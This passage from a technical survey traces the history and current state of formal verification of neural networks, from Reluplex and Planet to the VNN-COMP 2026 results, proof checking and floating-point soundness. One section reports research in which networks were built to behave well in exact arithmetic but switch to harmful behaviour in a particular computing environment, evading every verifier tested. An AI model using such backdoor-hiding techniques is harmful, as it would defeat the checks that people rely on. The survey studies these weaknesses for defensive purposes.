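*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* repeats the finding, but it comes from the same group, so it is not independent confirmation. Its tool, Neurify, settled 178 ACAS Xu queries, apparently the original 171 and seven new ones, and found 141 safe and 37 violated. These totals are consistent with all 130 of Reluplex's proofs being correct, but they cannot confirm each proof. Neurify also uses outward rounding, but this does not guard against errors in the ordinary LP solver it depends on.

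### Testing verifiers for wrong answers

Comparing tools is still the main way to find errors, and it has become more systematic. Since 2020, researchers have run an annual competition, VNN-COMP, in which verifiers answer the same queries on comparable hardware. In the 2026 edition, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150.

The organisers of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, usually don't know the right answer in advance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that when tools disagree, the organisers require the tool that reports a violation to supply a valid counterexample. A false proof is therefore penalised only if another tool finds the violation.

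Rounding is a problem even when checking a counterexample. Earlier editions allowed a counterexample to miss the constraints by a small tolerance. Suppose the query is whether the toy network, which computes |x|, can output at least 0.25005 for an x between -0.25 and 0.25. The correct answer is no, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, x = 0.2501 would pass as a counterexample, so both "yes" and "no" could count as correct.

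The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. The organisers run the network on the submitted input in a fixed software environment and check the output. If the output misses its constraint by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof. In the example, x = 0.25 gives an output of 0.25, which is within that margin, so a tool could earn full points for a violation that doesn't exist. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed environment also rounds its results, so the verdict on very close cases still depends on numerical details.

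*SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses the missing answers by building violations into the test networks. It trains 26 networks to give wrong answers at chosen points while behaving correctly and robustly almost everywhere else. Standard attacks have trouble finding these points, so a verifier has to do its full analysis. The networks contain 206 hidden counterexamples in total and cover several architectures and activation functions. They exposed bugs in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition; NeuralSAT; and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex.

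The α,β-CROWN team then proposed a version of this benchmark for the 2025 competition. Every query in it is SAT, so an UNSAT answer probably means the verifier has a bug, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). A tool that passes may still be wrong on other networks.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

A more direct remedy, which Katz and colleagues suggested in 2017, is for the verifier to output a proof with its answer. A counterexample already proves a SAT answer, but a proof of an UNSAT answer has to account for the whole search.

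A proof for query B (whether the toy network can output at least 0.5 for x between -0.25 and 0.25) would record the split on the first hidden node. For the active branch, it would list the intermediate facts, or lemmas, that the second node is inactive and that y equals x. Combining these with x ≤ 0.25 and y ≥ 0.5 would give 0.5 ≤ 0.25, which is impossible. The other branch would have a similar entry.

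A checker only has to confirm these steps. It doesn't need to search, choose pivots or decide where to split, so it can be much simpler than the verifier. It also repeats only the necessary steps, so it can use slower, exact arithmetic.

Real proofs are far larger. Reluplex needed 548,496 splits to prove ACAS Xu property 6 on a single network, and a proof would have to refute every resulting branch. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the proofs take up a lot of memory and that the verifier has to switch off any optimisation the proof format cannot express.

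One such optimisation is abstraction, which replaces the network with a smaller one whose behaviour covers that of the original. The paper proposes splitting the proof into two parts, one showing that the property holds for the smaller network and the other showing that the smaller network covers the original.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method that also makes the proofs smaller, by removing lemmas that the final contradictions don't need. Its best version shrank proofs by 37% to 82% on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

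Trusting a verifier's proof requires trusting the program that checks it. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could introduce rounding errors of its own. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first certified proof checker for neural network verification, meaning one formally guaranteed to be correct. That checker still has to be integrated into the programming tools that would rely on it, and many verifiers don't produce proofs.

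Katz and Barrett, who co-wrote *Reluplex*, have also worked on a common format. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a SAT solver that produces proofs. The combined verifier writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, so an independent program can check them. It also uses the proofs to learn from contradictions during the search, much as Planet uses elastic filtering. It produced valid proofs in the vast majority of cases and was significantly faster than existing tools with comparable proofs. Isac and colleagues note that only a handful of verifiers produce proofs.

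The alternative is to prove the verifier's own code correct. Several of these authors consider that close to infeasible for a complete tool, but it can work for part of one. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proves that the component of the verifier VeRAPAk that divides the input region into smaller pieces always stops and that its structure is correct. Users can swap the routines that verify each piece, and an error in one of those could still produce a wrong answer.

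### The network on paper and the network in use

Even a proof checked in exact arithmetic describes a function over real numbers. The network that runs in an aircraft or a phone rounds after almost every operation, so its result depends on the number format and the order of operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 - 2²⁴ is 1 in both exact arithmetic and double precision, but single precision, which many networks use, gives 0 because it cannot store 2²⁴ + 1. Subtracting before adding 1 gives 1 in single precision too. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next.

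Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact function, from practical soundness, which concerns the outputs the deployed program can produce. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. For instance, outward rounding guarantees a range that contains the exact result, but the same calculation in a different order can produce a rounded result outside that range. More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help unless the deployed network uses it too.

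To show that the difference can matter, they constructed networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but switch to harmful behaviour in a particular computing environment. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. This is strong evidence against relying on a verifier to detect deliberate tampering, since an attacker who knows the environment can hide such behaviour from it. It is weaker evidence about untampered networks, where rounding differences are usually small, so a proof that holds with some margin will probably carry over. However, Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reordering operations alone created adversarial inputs.

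DLV obtains each label by running the network's own code, so its counterexamples are real for the software and hardware on which it runs. Reluplex, Planet and the MILP verifiers analyse the weights as exact numbers, and their counterexamples have to be confirmed by running the network separately. This advantage doesn't extend to DLV's "safe" verdicts, because an environment with different rounding could change a label even at a point that DLV has checked.

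*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies how to certify networks under the floating-point arithmetic that computers actually use. Szász and colleagues point to another option, which is to change the network's arithmetic to fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. The rounding error then has a known limit that a verifier can include in its proof.

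## Whether a specialised solver was needed

Katz and colleagues called verification "experimentally beyond the reach of general-purpose tools" and built Reluplex for that reason. Several other groups nevertheless used general-purpose solvers, Gurobi or CPLEX, and found that tight bounds on each node's value made these solvers much faster.

The two experiences suggest different explanations for the progress of 2017. If it came from the way Reluplex and Planet search, a verifier needs a solver written for ReLUs. If it came from bound tightening, any good solver could have benefited, and the main task would be to calculate the bounds and pass them to the solver. Four groups published relevant comparisons, though each was testing its own tool.

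### Reluplex against five general-purpose solvers

Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex, Gurobi and four SMT solvers on two arbitrarily chosen ACAS Xu networks. Each of the eight queries asked whether one output could reach a given constant, and all eight were SAT. The limit was four hours per query. These are the times in seconds, with a dash where a solver gave no answer:

| Solver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
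|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Z3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Yices | 1 | 37 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| MathSat | 2,040 | 9,780 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gurobi | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 93 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Reluplex solved all eight queries in a total of just over two minutes. Gurobi was faster on the three it solved, but its logs showed that it timed out whenever it had to split a query into cases.

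According to the appendix, Katz and colleagues encoded the networks for Gurobi by giving each ReLU two 0-1 variables, one per phase, and requiring exactly one of them to be 1. This is equivalent to the usual big-M encoding with a single variable. They used the same "very large" constant M for every node. With such an M, the relaxed problem puts almost no upper limit on a node's output, so its solution is of little help in choosing which phases to try. Gurobi can compute better constants from the ranges of the inputs, but Fischetti and Jo found that solvers do this rather inaccurately.

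Reluplex, by contrast, tightened bounds after every pivot. The test therefore compared a specialised solver with good bounds to a general one that started from very poor bounds, so it cannot show whether the specialisation or the bounds mattered.

The SMT solvers also had no special way of handling ReLUs, which they received as if-then-else expressions, and they calculated with exact fractions, which is slower than floating-point arithmetic. Z3 and CVC4 found no answer in four hours to a query that took Reluplex two seconds. Even a hundredfold slowdown would not explain that difference, so enumerating phases was probably the bigger problem.

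All eight queries were SAT, so the test also doesn't measure how the solvers compare at proving properties. A solver can answer a SAT query quickly if it happens to try the right phases early. Most of Reluplex's later results on the ACAS Xu networks were proofs, and Katz and colleagues report no runs of the other solvers on those queries.

### Planet's constraints in other solvers

Ehlers ran a test that separates the two explanations better. He gave Gurobi and Yices his 500 vehicle-collision queries twice, first in the basic encoding and then with the constraints of Planet's linear relaxation added. The times for the second runs include the time Planet took to compute the constraints.

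From slowest to fastest, the overall order was:

1. Gurobi with the basic encoding
2. Yices with the basic encoding
3. Yices with Planet's constraints
4. Planet
5. Gurobi with Planet's constraints

Gurobi went from last place to first with the added constraints. The solver, queries and computer stayed the same, so the constraints must account for the change. This is the clearest evidence from the 2017 comparisons that a general-purpose solver could do well when given good bounds.

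The comparison is weaker evidence against Planet's own search. Planet spent most of its time solving LPs with the free solver GLPK, while Gurobi, as Ehlers points out, is a highly optimised commercial product. Planet might have come first with a faster LP solver. Ehlers also notes that the comparison is slightly unfair to Yices, the only tool that used exact arithmetic.

However, most of the collision queries were easy, and both tools timed out on the only digit-reading query on which Ehlers reports running Gurobi.

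### A MILP verifier against Reluplex

Tjeng and colleagues made the strongest claim for a general-purpose solver. Their verifier, which passes a tightened mixed-integer linear program to Gurobi, was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that makes the network give a handwritten digit a chosen wrong label. They measured the size of a change by how much it altered the most-changed pixel.

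The Reluplex times come from a 2018 paper by Weng and others, so the Reluplex and MILP times were probably measured on different computers. The task also favours MILP, because Reluplex can find the smallest change only through a series of yes-or-no queries. These two differences could plausibly explain a factor of ten or so in speed, but hardly a factor of a thousand.

Their other experiment is more useful here because it kept the solver fixed. They removed one improvement at a time from their verifier and measured the average time per image, in seconds, on a digit-recognition network with 4,804 ReLUs.

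| Version of the verifier | Computing bounds | Solving the MILP | Cases explored | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.44 | 0.08 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Without trying interval arithmetic first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 1.9 | 0% |
| With bounds that cover all possible images | 1.49 | 56.47 | 650 | 0.5% |
| With one constant per node instead of two bounds | 4,465 | 133 | 1,279 | 3% |

(The third row leaves out about an hour that the verifier spent computing the general bounds once.)

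Gurobi ran the search in every row, so the differences come from the bounds and how the verifier obtained them. The complete version settled over 95% of the images without a split, so a specialised search could have improved almost nothing.

These conditions were favourable, however, because the robust training and small input regions had fixed most phases in advance. An ACAS Xu query can cover the full range of an aircraft's speed, which leaves far more nodes that can be in either phase.

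### Branch and bound as a common framework

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, by Bunel and colleagues, treats Reluplex and Planet as special cases of branch and bound, the procedure that MILP solvers already used. This gives a way to compare the methods part by part.

The framework first puts every query into a standard form. It adds layers to the end of the network so that there is a single output z, which is zero or negative exactly when the input violates the property. The property then holds if the smallest possible value of z is positive. To find out, a verifier repeats these steps, starting with the whole input region:

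1. **Pick** a region that is still undecided.
2. **Split** it into smaller parts, either by dividing the range of an input or by fixing the phase of a node.
3. **Bound** the smallest value of z in each part. A relaxation gives a lower limit. Running the network on any input in the part gives an upper limit, because the minimum cannot be higher than a value the network actually produces.
4. **Prune** every part whose lower limit is above 0, since it cannot contain a violation.

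The answer is SAT if some input gives a z of 0 or less, and UNSAT if the verifier has pruned every part.

Query B is whether the toy network, which computes y = |x|, can output at least 0.5 for x between -0.25 and 0.25. In standard form, z = 0.5 - y. Interval arithmetic shows only that y is at most 0.5, so z is at least 0, and this bound is just too weak to prune the region. The verifier therefore splits the input range at 0. In the left half, the first hidden node outputs 0 and the second at most 0.25, so z is at least 0.25. The same bound holds in the right half, with the nodes reversed. The verifier prunes both halves and returns UNSAT.

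The triangle relaxation would have given a limit of 0.25 before any split. A verifier can therefore spend its time on computing better bounds or on making more splits, and the tools of 2017 differed widely in how they balanced the two.

| Method | What it splits on | Relaxation used for pruning | How it looks for a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | A node it has repaired too often | Looser than the triangle | Repairs nodes whose input and output disagree |
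| Planet | A node chosen by the SAT solver | Triangle, computed before the search | Waits until every node has a phase |
| BaB | The input with the widest range | Triangle, recomputed for every part | Tries random inputs |
| BaBSB | The input that gives the best quick bounds | Triangle, recomputed for every part | Tries random inputs |
| reluBaB | A node's phase | Triangle, recomputed for every part | Tries random inputs |

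The last three are the group's own methods. BaBSB chooses which input to split by estimating the lower limits each split would give, using a method by Kolter and Wong. This method constructs a solution to the dual of the LP, a companion problem in which every permitted solution gives a valid limit for the original. The limits are loose but very fast to compute, and BaBSB uses them only to rank the possible splits.

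The basic framework doesn't include conflict analysis, which both Reluplex and Planet use to learn which combinations of phases are impossible. Bunel and colleagues describe conflict analysis as an additional way to prune the search.

### Results on shared benchmarks

Bunel and colleagues ran all the methods on one core of the same type of computer, with a limit of two hours and 20 GB of memory per query. They counted a false counterexample as a failure. They wanted to include a MILP verifier, but no code was public, so they wrote their own, MIPplanet. It gives Gurobi the encoding with separate lower and upper bounds for each node, and takes these bounds from Planet's relaxation.

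On 188 ACAS Xu queries, Reluplex did best among the existing approaches, solving 149 within the time limit. BaBSB solved 185 within one hour and matched Reluplex's total in about a hundredth of the time. Planet solved none of the SAT queries.

Reluplex's lead over MIPplanet on ACAS Xu weakens the case for MILP somewhat. In MIPplanet, Gurobi had good bounds from the start, unlike in the test by Katz and colleagues, but it still solved fewer queries than Reluplex. The very large M was therefore not the only reason for Gurobi's poor result in 2017.

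The cost of examining one case helps to explain what did matter. Bunel and colleagues measured it on 20 of the ACAS Xu queries:

| Method | Average time per case |
|---|---|
| Planet | 0.0015 s |
| MIPplanet | 0.017 s |
| Reluplex | 0.30 s |
| reluBaB | 1.69 s |
| BaBSB | 1.81 s |
| BaB | 2.11 s |

BaBSB took over a thousand times as long as Planet on each case, but it needed so many fewer cases that it was much faster overall. Choosing carefully which input to split on reduced the number of cases about tenfold compared with BaB. Splitting on inputs instead of phases made little difference by itself, since BaB and reluBaB performed similarly.

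Most of the remaining gain came from recomputing the bounds after every split, which reluBaB does and Planet does not. The group's methods were written in Python and used Gurobi to solve the LPs, while Planet and Reluplex were written in C++ and used GLPK. A faster LP solver could solve each case faster, but it would not by itself reduce the number of cases.

Recomputing bounds doesn't always save time. On Ehlers's shallow collision network, reluBaB was much slower than the other methods. On the same queries, Gurobi returned several false counterexamples when Bunel and colleagues gave it the network without any special treatment. It had stopped at solutions where z was exactly 0, and because of the large constants in the encoding, some of these were not real violations. MIPplanet avoided the problem by minimising z and stopping only when it found a negative value.

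Bunel and colleagues also compared several versions of the MILP encoding. On the ACAS Xu networks, Gurobi ran much slower with bounds from interval arithmetic than with bounds from Planet's relaxation. Replacing a node's two bounds with a single constant also slowed it, but far less than the 1,300-fold slowdown that Tjeng and colleagues measured. The results probably differ because Bunel and colleagues changed only the final MILP, after computing good bounds. Tjeng and colleagues also used the single constant while computing the bounds, so the error could grow from layer to layer. Computing bounds took 97% of the time in their experiment.

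A third set of 27 queries used networks that decide whether a digit is odd or even. No method solved more than half of them. Running times rose similarly across methods as the networks grew, which suggests that some queries are hard for any solver.

This was the best controlled of the four comparisons, although the group was promoting its own methods and had written the MILP verifier it compared them with. The results are consistent with the earlier ones if the size of the input region affects which approach works best. For a small region around one image, bounds computed at the start can fix most ReLU phases, and a general-purpose solver can settle the others. For a large region, the initial bounds are too loose, and the verifier has to tighten them as it searches. ReluVal's speed on the ACAS Xu networks supports this explanation, because ReluVal also split the input region and computed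 new bounds for each piece, without using simplex.

Tight bounds were probably more important than a simplex method or SAT solver adapted to ReLUs. A verifier still needed specialised code, because general-purpose solvers did not compute such bounds well by themselves. Tjeng and colleagues suggested combining the approaches by splitting the input region and giving Gurobi a separate MILP for each half.

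### The leading verifiers in 2026

Later comparisons come mainly from VNN-COMP, an annual competition. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes rules that remove some weaknesses of the 2017 tests. The organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost, and participants choose their settings before the final test sets become public.

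Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,373 queries in its main track. These queries formed 24 benchmarks, and the best tool on each benchmark received 100 points, so the highest possible score was 2,400. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the top four tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that came ninth:

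| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Violations found | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

As in 2025, the best tools ran on graphics processors (GPUs) and combined branch and bound with linear bound propagation. Linear bound propagation is the faster alternative to the triangle and uses one line above and one below each undecided ReLU.

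α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, gets its name from two additions to this method. The α part chooses the slopes of the lower lines. In the toy network, let f₁ and f₂ be the outputs of the two hidden nodes, and let α₁ and α₂ be slopes between 0 and 1. The lower lines are

f₁ ≥ α₁x

f₂ ≥ -α₂x

so the output y is at least (α₁ - α₂)x. For x between -0.25 and 0.25, the slopes α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 give a lower limit of -0.25. Equal slopes give 0, which is the true minimum. α,β-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that raises the limit.

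The β part of α,β-CROWN includes the phase constraints from earlier splits in the bound calculation. The bounds therefore account for each split, as in reluBaB, but the tool doesn't have to solve new LPs. It also adds cutting planes, a technique from MILP solvers, to tighten the bounds further.

Vibecheck came second, solving 98% as many queries as the winner. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck optimises slopes in the same way and has its own branch-and-bound solver for GPUs.

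PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, computes bounds with zonotopes, which are symmetric, flat-sided shapes that represent how the values of different nodes depend on each other. It splits on inputs when the network is small and on ReLUs when it is larger, which fits the pattern in the 2017 results.

SuperSimple shows roughly how far a verifier can get without splitting. It first searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then computes bounds once, with optimised slopes, and returns "unknown" if they are too loose to prove the property. It found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Good initial bounds were therefore probably not enough for most of the proofs in the competition. The comparison is approximate, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and produced results on fewer benchmarks.

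The rankings also depend on how benchmarks are chosen and which network types each tool supports, as well as on the quality of the algorithms. Participants propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which belong in the main track. A tool scores nothing on network types it doesn't support, which puts small projects at a disadvantage. For example, nnenum produced results on 13 benchmarks, compared with 24 for α,β-CROWN.

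The ACAS Xu networks are still among the benchmarks. The time limits for all 186 queries add up to six hours, an average of just under two minutes each. In 2017, Reluplex took about ten days of computing time to produce its 166 answers. Hardware is also much faster now, so better algorithms account for only part of the difference.

Some queries are still difficult. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries for image classifiers that had been trained to be provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, the verifier timed out on 2,994 of them (5%), and on over 14% of the queries for one of the six networks. The competition now includes some of these queries.

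### What remains of MILP, clause learning and simplex

MILP is still used as a component of larger tools. On smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can compute tight bounds with its own method and then pass a MILP to Gurobi, much as Tjeng and colleagues did. Vibecheck also includes a MILP solver, and Bright, which came seventh, can pass individual cases to one during the search.

NeuralSAT is the closest of the leading tools to Planet, because it also learns clauses from contradictions. It proved more properties than PyRAT but finished behind it. Each wrong answer cancels the points from 15 correct ones, so NeuralSAT's errors may have kept it out of third place. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the team's statement that NeuralSAT, unlike many other tools, needs no tuning for individual benchmarks. Its result shows that clause learning can still be competitive, but not how much clause learning contributes,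 because NeuralSAT also computes bounds differently from the other tools.

LP solvers are still in use too. nnenum, which came eleventh in the competition, uses GLPK, as Reluplex and Planet did. But no team describes using Reluplex's central idea, which was to let a node's input and output be inconsistent and then repair them. Outside the competition, *Conv-Reluplex* still builds on it.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, did not take part in the 2026 competition, so the results don't show how it compares with the current leaders. Some recent research on Marabou, including PICID, has focused on proofs that an independent program can check, which the competition does not yet reward. Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term goal is to require such a proof for every UNSAT answer.

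## Whether 2017 was the start of the field

Kwiatkowska, one of DLV's creators, calls it the "first practical automated verification method" in *Safety Verification for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, the abstract of a 2018 lecture. The University of Liverpool, where Huang led a related project, said that the DLV paper by Huang and colleagues "initiated the study of the safety verification problem for modern deep neural networks". This was in a submission to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, an assessment that helps decide how much public research money UK universities receive. Liverpool submitted the text to show the paper's importance, so it is not an independent judgment.

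The entry supports the claim with a shortened link to a blog post by Ian Goodfellow, probably *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, June 2017). In that post, Goodfellow and Papernot credit Pulina and Tacchella with the first verification system, and Huang and colleagues with a better one that works on modern networks, so the post supports the word "modern" more than the word "initiated". They also warn that DLV cannot guarantee the absence of adversarial examples.

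### The case for 2017

Before October 2016, the few papers on verifying neural networks had appeared years apart, and each tested its method on its own very small network. By the end of 2017, nine groups had published methods, at least three had released their code, and newcomers could compare their methods with earlier tools.

Verifiable networks also became large enough to be useful. The ACAS Xu networks had 300 ReLUs each, about 15 times as many nodes as earlier tools could handle. Leofante and colleagues give the number of ReLUs as 1,800 in their 2018 survey, probably because they took 300 to be the size of each of the six layers.

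It is less clear that 2017 gave the field a shared benchmark. By September of that year, the Stanford group had not yet released its test scenarios. In 2018, Leofante and colleagues found that most papers still used their own case studies, apart from the MNIST digits. They called for a common library of test problems and standards that would let any verifier read any network.

### Earlier verifiers

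Interest in the problem is at least 15 years older than DLV. Leofante and colleagues trace it to papers by Zakrzewski in 2001 and by Pullum and others in 2007. This early work was mostly motivated by aircraft systems, and ACAS Xu also comes from aviation. Leofante and colleagues see Zakrzewski's method as an analytical way to check a network's accuracy, without an algorithm to automate the verification. They note that some authors consider his paper the first attempt at formal guarantees for neural networks.

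NeVer, the 2010 tool by Pulina and Tacchella, did have such an algorithm. They also used the violations it found to repair the network, changing its weights until the property held. None of the main tools of 2017 did this.

Their 2012 paper extended the approach to further properties, including local ones that concern only a region of the input space. The general question was therefore not new, although Kwiatkowska credits the DLV paper with introducing the definition of safety at a single input. By 2015, when Scheibler and colleagues published their pole-balancing work, researchers had combined trained networks, formal properties and general-purpose solvers in several ways.

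Leofante and colleagues call the 2010 paper "seminal", but two of the survey's four authors, Pulina and Tacchella, wrote that paper. Goodfellow and Papernot are more independent sources, since they belonged to neither group, although the DLV paper acknowledges discussions with them. They describe NeVer slightly inaccurately as a tool for proving that a network's output class stays constant near an input, because the 2010 network predicted a position rather than a class.

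NeVer showed in 2010 that automated verification was possible, but it led few others to work on the problem, which weakens the case for dating the field to that year. Over the next five years, the largest networks that researchers could verify grew only from a few hidden nodes to a few dozen at most.

### Causes outside the tools

Neural networks had changed since 2010. NeVer had to approximate a smooth curve, but a solver can represent the two straight pieces of a ReLU exactly. Goodfellow and Papernot attribute much of Reluplex's efficiency to this structure.

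Adversarial examples then created a demand for proofs. Leofante and colleagues, citing papers from 2014 and 2015, write that the discovery of these examples "refueled" research on verification. Goodfellow and Papernot write that testing gives a lower bound on how many inputs cause a failure, while a security engineer needs an upper bound.

The best evidence for this explanation is that several groups arrived at nearly the same MILP encoding within months of each other. If the Stanford and Oxford groups had published nothing, someone would probably still have verified a ReLU network in 2017.

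However, these conditions had existed for some time. Researchers had introduced ReLUs by 2011, and the first paper on adversarial examples had been public since 2013. The conditions explain why verification became possible and attractive, but not why groups only began publishing tools in quick succession in late 2016.

Researchers also worked on faster incomplete methods, which return "don't know" when their bounds are too loose. Kolter and Wong published one in late 2017, and in 2018 Huan Zhang and others introduced CROWN, which uses linear bound propagation. The exact tools of 2017 were much too slow to use in training, but these bounds are quick to compute, so researchers could train with them to produce networks that are easier to verify.

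### What later researchers built on

Later papers give different starting points, depending on what they are explaining. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, call Reluplex "seminal", mainly for its result that verification is NP-complete. The α,β-CROWN team lists among its sources the branch-and-bound framework of Bunel and colleagues, the MILP formulation of Tjeng and colleagues, and CROWN.

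Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 competition has 144 references. They include the papers on Reluplex, branch and bound, and MILP, but not those on DLV or Planet, nor any pre-2017 paper on verifying neural networks. The list is good evidence of which work today's tools draw on but weaker evidence of who came first, because the participants wrote most of the text to describe their own tools and had no reason to include a history.

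In 2017 and 2018, Reluplex was the usual baseline for new verifiers, including Sherlock, ReluVal and Neurify. NeVer was unsuitable as a baseline for these tools because it was built for smooth activation functions and far smaller networks.

The closest descendant of Reluplex's repair method may be a Marabou procedure that Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe as minimising the total violation of the ReLU constraints.

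#### ACAS Xu as a shared benchmark

The networks that Katz and colleagues verified have stayed in use longer than their algorithm and are now a standard benchmark in the competition. The current version of the benchmark has 186 queries instead of the original 171 because it checks the first four properties on all 45 networks.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each answered all 186 queries, proving 139 and finding violations in 47. The first 45 queries appear to be property 1, which took Reluplex hours per network on average. PyRAT proved each of them in under three seconds, not counting startup time.

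The benchmark no longer separates the best tools, and a tool can score well on it without proving its answers. SobolBox, which runs the network on many sample inputs and searches near the most extreme outputs, answered 84% of the queries without a known error. Its developer states that its UNSAT answers are unsound, since it could miss a violation between the samples. It still scores well because the competition counts correct answers, and guesses based on sampling are usually correct on these networks.

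Researchers have therefore begun to derive harder problems from the same networks. ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more ReLUs whose phase is undecided. Its 2026 benchmark uses ACAS Xu as one of four sources. Two other benchmarks from that year build on ACAS Xu. Judging by their names, one compares equivalent networks and the other tests whether an output moves in only one direction as an input increases.

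The NP-completeness proof in the Reluplex paper has also become the basis for a benchmark. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, and turned each into a network with parts inspired by those in the paper. The correct answers are known in advance, so the benchmark can show when a verifier's proof is false. All 14 penalties that the basic verifier SuperSimple received in 2026 came from these networks.

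#### Workshops, a format and a competition

The field's institutions appeared soon after the 2017 tools, but sources differ on exactly when. Ladner and colleagues call the 2026 meeting that hosted the competition the third International Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV), while Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, calls it the ninth. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* likewise calls the 2025 meeting the eighth.

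The longer count probably includes an older workshop on formal methods for autonomous systems that use machine learning. The workshop held its sixth edition in 2023, which fits a yearly series that began in 2018 and later became SAIV.

| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| 2018 | First meeting in the SAIV series, by the longer count |
| 2019 | Symposium on neural network verification at an AAAI conference |
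| 2020 | First VNN-COMP |
| 2021 | VNN-COMP adopts a common format for networks (ONNX) and one for properties (VNN-LIB) |
| 2024 | First SAIV, by the shorter count |
| December 2025 | Second version of VNN-LIB |

The VNN-COMP website dates the competition's role in the community from the 2019 symposium, although the first competition took place in 2020. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, each verifier had its own format for networks and properties before 2020. Anyone comparing two tools first had to translate the test problems.

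Pulina and Tacchella, the pioneers of 2010, also helped to solve this problem. With two others, they wrote the 2023 paper that Ladner and colleagues cite for VNN-LIB. Pulina and Tacchella's survey had called for common standards five years earlier.

The records suggest that automated verification began no later than 2010 and that a research community formed around it between 2017 and 2020. Reluplex became that community's first widely used baseline and the source of its most durable benchmark. The timing doesn't show how much of the growth the 2017 tools caused, because faster incomplete methods appeared in the same years and interest in adversarial examples was also rising. The claim that the DLV paper "initiated" the field is the hardest to support. The paper was the first of the new group and applied its method to much larger networks than the others did, but later verifiers rarely adopted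 its search method.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The competition gives the broadest picture of what current tools can do. These are some of its 2026 results, with the number of parameters (weights and biases) in each network:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Queries answered by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same label throughout a box of inputs | 1,080 of 1,080 |
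| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advice in given situations | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Local robustness | 123 of 200, leaving out ACT |
| Traffic-sign networks with weights of 1 or -1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Local robustness | 36 of 45, all violations |
| Photograph classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Local robustness | 160 of 200 |
| Photograph classifier with 200 classes | 3.6 million | Local robustness | 178 of 200 |
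| VGG16 | 138 million | Local robustness | 18 of 18 |

These figures don't measure how often a tool succeeds on an ordinary image. For the photograph classifiers, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that plain CROWN could already verify, so the remaining queries are harder than average.

Verifiers have advanced considerably since DLV, which could search only a small part of one layer of the VGG16 network. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved local robustness in all 18 queries on VGG16, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. The queries permitted changes to as little as a single pixel or as many as all 150,528 input values. These results give little information about the network's robustness in general, but they are proofs about a full-sized image classifier.

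The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG16, but α,β-CROWN settled only 61.5% of the queries about them. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain several kinds of non-linear operation besides ReLUs, and each needs its own approximation.

The transformers in this benchmark are also simpler than those in practical use. They have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The α,β-CROWN team replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. For each query, the verifier checks whether the label can change when every pixel value moves by at most one brightness level.

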